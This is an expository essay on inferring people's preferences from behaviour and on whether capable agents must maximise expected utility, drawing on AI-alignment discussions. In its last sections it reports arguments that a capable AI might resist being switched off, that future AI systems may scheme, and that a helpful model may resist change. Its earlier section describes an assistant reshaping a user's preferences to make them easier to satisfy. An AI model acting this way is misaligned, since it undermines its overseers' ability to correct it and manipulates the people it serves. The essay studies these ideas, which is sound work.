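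Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. One short instruction, "apply p to R", turns any pair (p, R) into the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The indifferent reading adds only a reward of zero to the policy, so it is about as simple as a pair can be. A rational reading can be equally simple if it gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, the same kind of reward that made every policy optimal at the start. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives an equally simple anti-rational reading.

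Any pair of a planner p and a reward function R, including the pair that correctly describes the traveller, can be reversed without changing the resulting policy. The planner −p treats every reward function as its negative, so −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. The reversed description is longer only by two minus signs, so an observer can't use simplicity to tell whether the traveller wants to catch the train or to miss it.

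These results assume a programming language in which reversing a planner takes little code, as it does in ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any reading people would find sensible is more complicated than the trivial ones, because it must specify the size of every bias. For example, it must specify that asking people about the last digits of their social security numbers affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann don't prove the conjecture, but the argument about reversal doesn't depend on it.

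### How observers get past the problem

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often match. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they didn't learn from observation. One likely assumption comes from the naive utility calculus. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that one act can fit many combinations of costs and rewards, and suggest that people treat actions as costly and outcomes as rewarding by default. Babies who expect the circle to take the short route already seem to rule out the possibility that it is trying, and failing, to avoid the other circle.

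A philosopher might go further and say that the anti-rational reading is mistaken about what wanting is. On this view, which resembles Daniel Dennett's account of beliefs and desires, to want something is partly to be disposed to do what brings it about, so someone who reliably catches trains doesn't want to miss them. This reply is persuasive about the taxi but helps less with ordinary mistakes. If someone pays more for chocolate after thinking about a large number, we can't tell how much she values chocolate from the principle that people usually pursue what they want.

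Inferring goals from brain activity also requires assumptions. An electric current that made certain cells fire more also made monkeys more willing to choose the juice offered in the wider range of amounts. The monkeys could be maximising the value those cells represent or, if more firing means less value, minimising it. Natural selection can't favour one kind of monkey over the other, because both drink the same juice.

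### Assuming an imperfect planner

Observers can also drop the assumption that other people plan well except for random errors. The noisy-choice rule treats mistakes as independent accidents, so someone who makes the same mistake every day looks as if she wants its result. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans and colleagues in which a program infers a person's preferences together with specific faults, such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting. Other programs estimate how many steps ahead an opponent looks in an economic game, or allow for people who plan in chunks.

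The example of Ann, who planned to read after one beer and then wanted a second, shows what such a program can gain. The table compares two observers who hear her choose the book at five and see her take the beer at seven. Both consider it equally likely beforehand that the book is worth 100 to Ann and the beer 60, or the reverse. Both use the noisy-choice rule with β at 0.1, but only the second assumes that Ann discounts as before, with k at 1 per hour.

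| Observer's assumption | Probability of both choices if she values the book more | Probability if she values the beer more | Conclusion that she values the book more |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 0.982 × 0.018 ≈ 0.018 | 0.018 × 0.982 ≈ 0.018 | 50% |
| Hyperbolic discounting | 0.622 × 0.731 ≈ 0.455 | 0.138 × 0.999 ≈ 0.138 | 77% |

The first observer has to treat one of Ann's choices as a fluke and can't tell which one. The second observer can explain both choices by supposing that Ann values the book more but finds the beer tempting when it is close.

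The second observer does better only if Ann really discounts this way. If she had learned at half past six that the book was dull, the 77 percent would be misplaced. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a wrong model of the person can lead a machine to make disastrous decisions with great confidence. They see more promise in a program that starts by assuming noisy rationality and then learns a person's systematic errors. This still relies on the modest assumption that people are closer to rational than to anti-rational.

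Resource rationality might supply a more principled theory of people's mistakes. An observer who accepted it could estimate how much time and effort thinking takes a person, and use that estimate to infer the person's goals from their actions. Ho and Griffiths recommend this approach for predicting what people will do in new situations. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that resource rationality could in theory explain many biases as good use of limited computation in the environment where humans evolved. But they think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and they object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as what evolution optimizes for.

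### Whether preferences are the right thing to infer

All these methods assume that a person has preferences for the observer to find. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) criticise AI researchers for treating preferences as basic. They object to the view that an AI system serves a person well when it maximises the satisfaction of her preferences. They argue that a preference ordering leaves out much of what people mean by their values, and that some values may have no common measure.

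Suppose two doctors prefer the same hospital, one for its patients and the other for its pay. If the hospital cut its pay, an assistant that had stored only their rankings would still give both doctors the same advice. A defender of utilities can answer that the assistant should learn how much each doctor values the patients and the pay. That works here, but it requires a rate at which each doctor would trade one for the other, and people often seem to settle on such rates only when asked.

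If people form preferences while answering questions, a machine that asks them questions or makes suggestions can influence the preferences it is trying to learn. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that matching a person's preferences at one moment may misrepresent her longer-term commitments. It adds that a system judged only by how well it satisfies expressed preferences could succeed by changing what people want. For example, if an assistant offered Ann a second beer every evening until she stopped bringing a book, her preferences would become easier to predict and satisfy.

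## Whether steering the world requires expected-utility structure

An assistant that offered Ann beer until she stopped bringing a book would be steering the world toward a state that scores well under its scoring rule. People also steer the world when they dig canals or train for a career, and some writers on AI treat people as evidence about what steering requires. If people can steer only because their planning resembles expected utility, then any other agent that steers as well as they do should resemble it too. That inference fails if people steer in some other way.

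### Paying to go in a circle

One argument for the inference uses money pumps. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, imagines someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She is about to get a slice of mushroom.

1. She pays a penny to have pineapple instead.
2. She swaps the pineapple for onion, at no charge.
3. She swaps the onion for mushroom, at no charge.

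She ends up with the slice she started with and a penny less. She would have kept the penny if she had ranked the three toppings consistently, though the argument doesn't establish which ranking she should have.

Yudkowsky argues for a single scale in a similar way. In his example, Robert runs a hospital and wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If he pays for the transplant while the hospital could still use ten more machines, he could save 29 more people by buying the machines instead. To rule out every such improvement, he has to choose roughly as if he had put a price on a life. He doesn't need to have a price in mind. In an experiment from 2000, most people were angry at him for even considering the question.

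For linear weighting, Yudkowsky uses a version of Allais's problem. A woman prefers a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. A switch is set to the $1 million prize, and a coin toss will decide whether she gets nothing or plays for whichever prize the switch selects. Before the toss, she faces the second pair of gambles, so she pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million prize. If the coin lands in her favour, she faces the first pair and pays another penny to move the switch back, which leaves her two pennies worse off than if she had left it alone.

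This money pump works only if she ignores her earlier plan when she makes the second choice. A resolute chooser would leave the switch where she had put it and get the gamble she wanted for one penny.

Yudkowsky describes these examples as illustrations, and says the proper argument for weighting by probability is a difficult result by the statistician Abraham Wald. He infers from all such arguments together that an agent will look as if it has probabilities and utilities if it isn't visibly defeating its own purposes. He expects this of a sufficiently advanced AI, at least approximately and by default. Perfect coherence would take too much computation, but a machine much smarter than people would still look coherent to them, because they wouldn't notice its mistakes.

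### Fragments of consequentialism

People visibly defeat their own purposes, yet they still get a lot done. In a discussion published in 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky considered why. Ngo asked what in humans comes closest to real consequentialism. Here the word means searching for actions whose predicted results score well, not the moral theory of the same name.

Yudkowsky answered that humans contain fragments of expected-utility structure. Their actions work, he wrote, "only insofar as they shadow consequentialism". A person can get food from very different starting places, so he argued that something inside her must, in effect, be searching for movements that end in food. He compared people to real engines, which don't look like the ideal engine in a physics textbook but still obey the laws of thermodynamics. On this view, human irrationality doesn't count against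 the theory, because the theory explains what people achieve and not everything they do.

Ngo suggested that following rules might be just as natural for a mind as pursuing outcomes. Yudkowsky replied that the world is too complicated for this. A traveller who considers ten yes-or-no facts about traffic, fares and timetables could face 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different situations. A complete rule book would need an entry for each, whereas a planner needs only her goal and a way of predicting results. Ngo accepted this but still saw no reason why a mind's highest goals should concern outcomes rather than something like obedience.

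Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, added that people follow rules partly because rule-followers are easier to predict and therefore to trust, and that people willingly accept some loss of competence in return.

If Yudkowsky's "only" is right, people should do worse wherever they depart from consequentialist planning. Sometimes they do, as when players avoided a loss and so missed the larger gain that came after it. The toxin puzzle is less favourable to his claim, since someone who could keep a resolution that looks pointless would be a million dollars richer. Yudkowsky could reply that a disposition to keep resolutions is good because of its results. But then steering requires only that a person's dispositions have good results, and her choices from moment to moment may not follow the Bellman equation at all.

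### A theory or a metaphor?

Ngo's deeper objection is that expected utility is well defined only in limited, artificial domains. In a lottery or a board game, everybody knows what the outcomes are and how to score them. Outside such cases, Ngo couldn't tell whether "consequentialism" was precise enough to predict anything. *Shah and Yudkowsky*, a later discussion in the same series, opens with extracts from this argument. In them, Ngo compares the idea to George Soros's theory of reflexivity, which Soros can apply to almost any event after it has happened. He therefore asked for advance predictions to test whether the idea was precise or merely suggestive.

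Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong test because probability theory is more like arithmetic than like Newton's theory of gravity. Newton's theory is a claim about the world, and it led astronomers to Neptune. We don't expect arithmetic to lead to such discoveries, but we can check whether a particular pile of apples behaves as arithmetic assumes. Ngo answered that it is clear how to apply calculus to a planet, but that he had no comparably clear way to apply consequentialism to a mind.

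Ngo seems right about the full theory. Nobody knows how to list the outcomes of a thirty-year career, let alone check whether a person weights them in proportion to their probability. Yudkowsky's example about food is clearer, because an experimenter can block one route to the food and see whether the person finds another. But finding another route is evidence of forecasting and very little evidence of the other features.

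### Coherent robots without goals

Getting from forecasting to the rest of the theory requires the coherence arguments, but an agent can meet their requirements without trying to achieve anything. Shah, whose essay includes the proof that any behaviour maximises something, gives the example of a robot that only twitches. It can't be money-pumped, because it never accepts a trade. An agent that always takes the action whose name comes first in the alphabet can't be money-pumped either. Both count as maximising expected utility for some utility function.

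The twitching robot might be intelligent, since some part of it could predict the future very well without affecting how it moves. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a machine, but points out that this is a fact about the people who build machines. It is reasonable to argue that advanced AI will pursue goals because people will want it to run companies and cure diseases, but that argument doesn't depend on coherence.

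The gap matters because the usual warnings about utility maximisers are about goals. For example, the warning that a slightly wrong utility function could be disastrous applies to functions that describe a simple, far-reaching goal and get an important part of it wrong. By contrast, if a function gives 1 to acceptable histories of the world and 0 to the others, but mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which someone stubs a toe, the mistake leads at worst to a stubbed toe.

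In his discussion with Yudkowsky, Shah agreed that plans with a large effect on the world need consequentialist reasoning. Somebody has to forecast what might happen, notice obstacles and look for ways around them, or the plan soon fails. So he thinks that steering requires forecasting aimed at a goal, and that coherence alone provides neither the forecasting nor the goal.

### Who would run the pump?

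Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, rejects all three premises that the argument from money pumps needs: that anyone who violates any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms can be money-pumped, that advanced AI will avoid such pumps, and that knowing this would help to predict what the AI does.

The first premise fails for continuity. A woman might prefer £100 to £10, and £10 to losing a hand, yet turn down any gamble that risked her hand for the £100, however small the risk. If she holds a ticket that pays £100 but carries a one-in-a-million chance of losing the hand, she will swap it for a certain £99.99. She would pay the same penny to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. That may be foolish, but the penny buys her a lower risk, so she isn't certain to end up worse off and this isn't a money pump. Some philosophers also doubt that agents with incomplete preferences can be money-pumped,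 at least when the question is how an AI will behave.

Against the second premise, Bales points to company boards. Competition puts boards under pressure to decide well, yet many of them vote by majority:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Alice and Bob outvote Carol for X over Y, Bob and Carol outvote Alice for Y over Z, and Alice and Carol outvote Bob for Z over X. The board has the same circular preferences as the woman with the pizza, although each director's ranking is consistent. Companies keep voting this way, presumably because nobody exploits the cycle to take their money, or because the benefits of voting outweigh that risk.

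A money pump threatens an agent mainly if someone else knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to trade. Such a person usually has easier methods, such as lying, threatening force, or trading shares with people who know less about them, and these work even on victims with coherent preferences. An AI might benefit more from effort spent teaching it about the stock market than from the same effort spent making it coherent.

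Coherence also has drawbacks. Calculating expected utility exactly is intractable when an agent distinguishes many possible states of the world. An agent with circular preferences may also have reason not to build a coherent successor. If the woman with the pizza built a machine that ranked onion first, pineapple second and mushroom third, the machine would pay to swap mushroom for onion, but she would pay to avoid that trade.

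The third premise fails because any behaviour maximises some utility function. To predict what an AI will do, we would need to know roughly what its utility function looks like, for instance from how engineers train similar systems. But Bales observes that most of the prediction may then come from knowing the AI's goals, and expected utility theory may add little.

Bales concludes only that pressure to be competent will push AI somewhat closer to expected utility, especially in situations it often meets or where others might exploit it. The same seems roughly true of people. Shopkeepers who set inconsistent prices lose money to their customers and learn from it, but hardly anyone tries to profit from a person's inconsistent views about careers.

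### Caring about conduct

Even if an agent has goals, they may not be about outcomes alone. Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces motives and what this implies for AI, argues for this in the comments on Salamon (2024), *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*. "VNM" stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern.

Byrnes thinks that any intelligent mind must care somewhat about the future, because one that didn't would just writhe about. But people can want anything they have a concept of, including following a norm, being helpful or being a certain kind of person. Someone who learns that her choices would let another person money-pump her can answer that she still wants to act that way. The pump shows a mistake only if she cared about nothing but the final outcome. Of the seven features, she has forecasting but lacks outcome-only valuation.

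According to one hypothesis, clever agents lose these other concerns. As a person reflects more, her wishes about the distant future would gradually crowd out her wish to act well, even if they were weak at first. Someone suggested to Byrnes that this would happen partly because ideas like virtue become vague under scrutiny, whereas the state of the world is easier to define. Byrnes doesn't find this convincing. An agent judges a plan to change its motives by its current motives, so someone who cares about honesty will think badly of a plan to stop caring about it. The usual argument that agents protect their goals therefore applies to norms too.

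Yudkowsky's position is closer to this than it might seem. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, he allows that a person may value feeling certain while she waits for the coin to land, but he objects that a minute of comfort is rarely worth giving up the chance of another $4 million.

### Long plans and immediate rewards

Byrnes also suggests, as a "hot take", that people almost exclusively do what is immediately rewarding. He explains that people can still save for decades because making a long-term plan and taking its first step can both feel good straight away, often thanks to other people's approval. A couple saving for a house get approval when they announce the plan and again when they open the account. People much less often accumulate money just to keep their options open, and others regard those who do with some suspicion, although a planner who cared only about outcomes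 would find it sensible.

Ann's second beer shows how this could work. At seven o'clock the beer was worth 60 to her and the book, an hour away, was worth 50. If keeping to her plan in front of a friend also gives her immediate satisfaction, worth 15, at being someone who sticks to a plan, then refusing the beer is worth 65. She refuses it, even if she discounts the future as steeply as before.

This hypothesis implies that people's long-range steering depends on what those around them admire. It fits the finding that players kept to their first restaurant more often when somebody sat reading in the same room. But "immediately rewarding" could explain any finished plan if finishing counts as proof that planning felt good. A better test is whether people abandon secret plans more often than equally valuable plans they have told others about, as they should if approval sustains long plans.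 Some people save in secret for years, so approval can't be the whole explanation unless they also reward themselves by imagining it.

### A couple and a coin

A different challenge to the theory comes from agents made of several parts. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, uses the example of a couple who want to be fair to each other. The husband wants to live on the coast and the wife in the mountains, and they would rather toss a fair coin than choose either place outright.

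The expected utility of the coin toss is an average of the utilities of the two places, so no utility function over the places can make the toss strictly better than both. The same is true in Machina's example of the mother with one treat.

Now give each partner 1 for living in the preferred place and 0 otherwise. If they end up on the coast with probability q, the husband's expected share is q and the wife's is 1 − q. If the couple maximise the product of the two shares, then

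- coast: 1 × 0 = 0
- mountains: 0 × 1 = 0
- fair coin: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

and they toss the coin. They don't simply like tossing coins, because a town between the two that was worth 0.6 to each of them would score 0.36 and beat the toss.

Another advantage of the product over a sum is that the couple needn't decide whose feelings are stronger. Multiplying all the husband's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the ranking stays the same. But they do have to agree on where to set each person's zero. If the husband's utilities were 2 and 1 instead of 1 and 0, the mountains would score 1 × 1 = 1 and beat the coin, which would score 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

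A couple who choose this way violate independence. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the husband's employer will send them to the coast, and otherwise they can choose. Choosing the mountains gives each of them a half share, for a product of 0.25, while choosing the coast gives 1 × 0 = 0. If the employer might send them to the mountains instead, they should choose the coast. Their choice when they are free to choose therefore depends on where the employer might have sent them.

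The couple also have to stick with the result of the first toss, as Machina's mother did, even though it scores 0 and another toss would score 0.25. If they do, the pump with the switch won't work on them either.

One could say instead that the couple maximise expected utility and that fairness is part of the outcome. Salamon accepts that this is possible, but finds it more natural to say that they violate independence. For steering, it matters more that a marriage in which one partner always gives way may not last, since a couple who have separated can't carry out joint plans. Salamon suggests that the mind may be similar, if it consists of many small agents that stay together only while they are treated fairly.

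### Other patterns for a mind

Anna Salamon, who co-founded an organisation that teaches reasoning skills, uses this example to support her guess that a mind can follow any of several simple patterns, each of which reinforces itself for a while. People sometimes calculate their expected utility and protect their goals from change. She asks whether every mind would come to do this as it grew cleverer, or whether people happened to discover some simple mathematics and modelled themselves on it. On her guess, people who believe that rationality means maximising will practise it and get better at it, just as people who admired some other pattern would get better at that.

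Salamon's main candidate for another pattern is an economy, an idea she credits to Garrabrant. Suppose a farmer and a baker have 100 coins each, then learn that there might be a flood, which matters only to the farmer. The farmer spends 60 coins on barriers. If no flood comes, he has 40 coins to the baker's 100, so the economy produces more of what the baker wants. The chance of a flood has changed what the economy "prefers" when there isn't one, which violates independence. The economy has no fixed utilities either, because influence keeps passing between people with different goals. Yet economies become better at getting things done over time. Salamon admits she can't explain how an economy protects itself against thieves and invaders, but says she also can't explain how a maximiser keeps its own parts from taking on new goals.

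Several commenters objected. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where she published the essay, thinks money pumps are still a good reason to be coherent, since hardly anyone would pay for a taxi from New York to San Francisco and then for another straight back. In his view, anyone who can't be pumped satisfies the theory, however they think and even if nobody could write down their utility function. His argument defends the as-if claim but gives up the process claim. It also needs some limit on what counts as an outcome, because somebody who loves taxi rides could coherently make the round trip.

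Another commenter expects a single, elegant replacement for the theory rather than several equally good patterns, because science usually finds more order than people imagined. Salamon replied that evolution has produced eyes, sonar and the sense of smell, which do some of the same work and have all lasted. The comparison partly supports her, but those senses all detect real things, and different patterns of mind might likewise share a common core, such as forecasting.

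Third, a planner may not need to put her goals on a single scale before she starts searching. Someone designing a vase wants it strong, light, cheap and beautiful. Older optimisation methods required the designer to combine these goals into one number first, but she may not know how much heavier a vase she would accept for extra strength until she has several good vases in front of her. On this account, she makes the trade-offs at the end of the search, which also fits the evidence that people work out such trade-offs only when they need them.

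### Acts as part of the world

One can also keep expected utility and relax the assumptions behind it. One commenter recommends the framework that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. Savage's theory separates acts, states and consequences, and requires preferences over every way of assigning consequences to states, so the traveller would have to rank even an act that gives her a walk in the sunshine if it rains. The theory also assumes that her choice doesn't affect which state is actual.

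In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, acts, states and consequences are all propositions, and the agent has to compare only propositions that she thinks could be true. The desirability V of "A or B", where A and B can't both be true, is an average weighted by probability:

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

For the couple, "we toss a coin" means "we toss and get the coast, or we toss and get the mountains". If each of these outcomes is worth 0.7 to them, and going to either place without a toss is worth 0.5, they should toss. They don't need to rank the contradictory lotteries that von Neumann and Morgenstern's method would require them to rank.

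An agent in this framework can also treat her own choices as evidence about the world, because they are part of it. The framework still weights outcomes linearly, so it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the couple are right to maximise a product. It also allows fairness to count as part of an outcome, so the theory can still fit any behaviour.

### What steering needs

None of these writers uses the list of seven features, but their arguments imply views about it. They agree most about forecasting. Yudkowsky, Shah and Byrnes all think that an agent can't have large, reliable effects on the world without predicting the results of its actions, and Ngo conceded that rules can't simply replace prediction.

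Yudkowsky requires the most structure beyond that. He argues for beliefs separate from values, linear weighting and a single scale of value, at least as a good approximation, and his money pump for Allais's choices assumes forward-looking choice. Bales expects agents to approach these features only where doing so benefits them. Garrabrant's example of a couple lacks linear weighting and forward-looking choice, and Salamon's example of an economy lacks fixed utilities. Hardly anyone says that agents must value only outcomes. Byrnes rejects this for people, Ngo sees no reason to expect it of every mind, and Shah's example of a twitching robot shows that coherence doesn't require it.

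The human cases support forecasting most strongly, but people can forecast well whether they are pursuing an outcome, keeping a promise or playing a game. These cases therefore give some reason to expect that a capable AI will search for plans that work, but much less reason to expect that it will care only about the outcomes of those plans.

Yudkowsky, Ngo and Shah draw different conclusions about AI from this. In their 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky argued that a system good enough at hard scientific problems would have learned general methods of getting results and would be close to using them for anything else, much as a system that can drive red cars can nearly drive blue ones. He also thought it unnatural for such a system to let people switch it off. Ngo expected that AI could become better than humans at understanding the world while remaining less inclined to pursue its own goals. Shah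 accepted that consequentialist reasoning is the frightening part, but thought there was a fair chance it would be aimed at acceptable goals even without much special effort.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) connects the prediction to the source of an AI's competence. He thinks that when a language model produces a step in a skilful plan, it almost always does so because a human would have written that step. He expects scheming to be much more of a problem for future AI systems than for those of 2025. In the comments on Salamon's essay, he notes that even models trained to be helpful may resist change if they want to remain helpful in future and no other concern overrides this.

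Competition could still favour pure maximisers. An AI that cares only about making paperclips will make more of them, other things being equal, than one that also cares about leaving humans in control. Byrnes regards this as true almost by definition, and hopes that people will avoid building the first kind or limit the resources it can get. Salamon is less sure that such an AI would fill the world with copies of itself. An agent that wanted only to map one branch of mathematics might do better to create researchers who loved mathematics in general, even though their goals would differ from its own, because it wouldn't have the resources to supervise them all.
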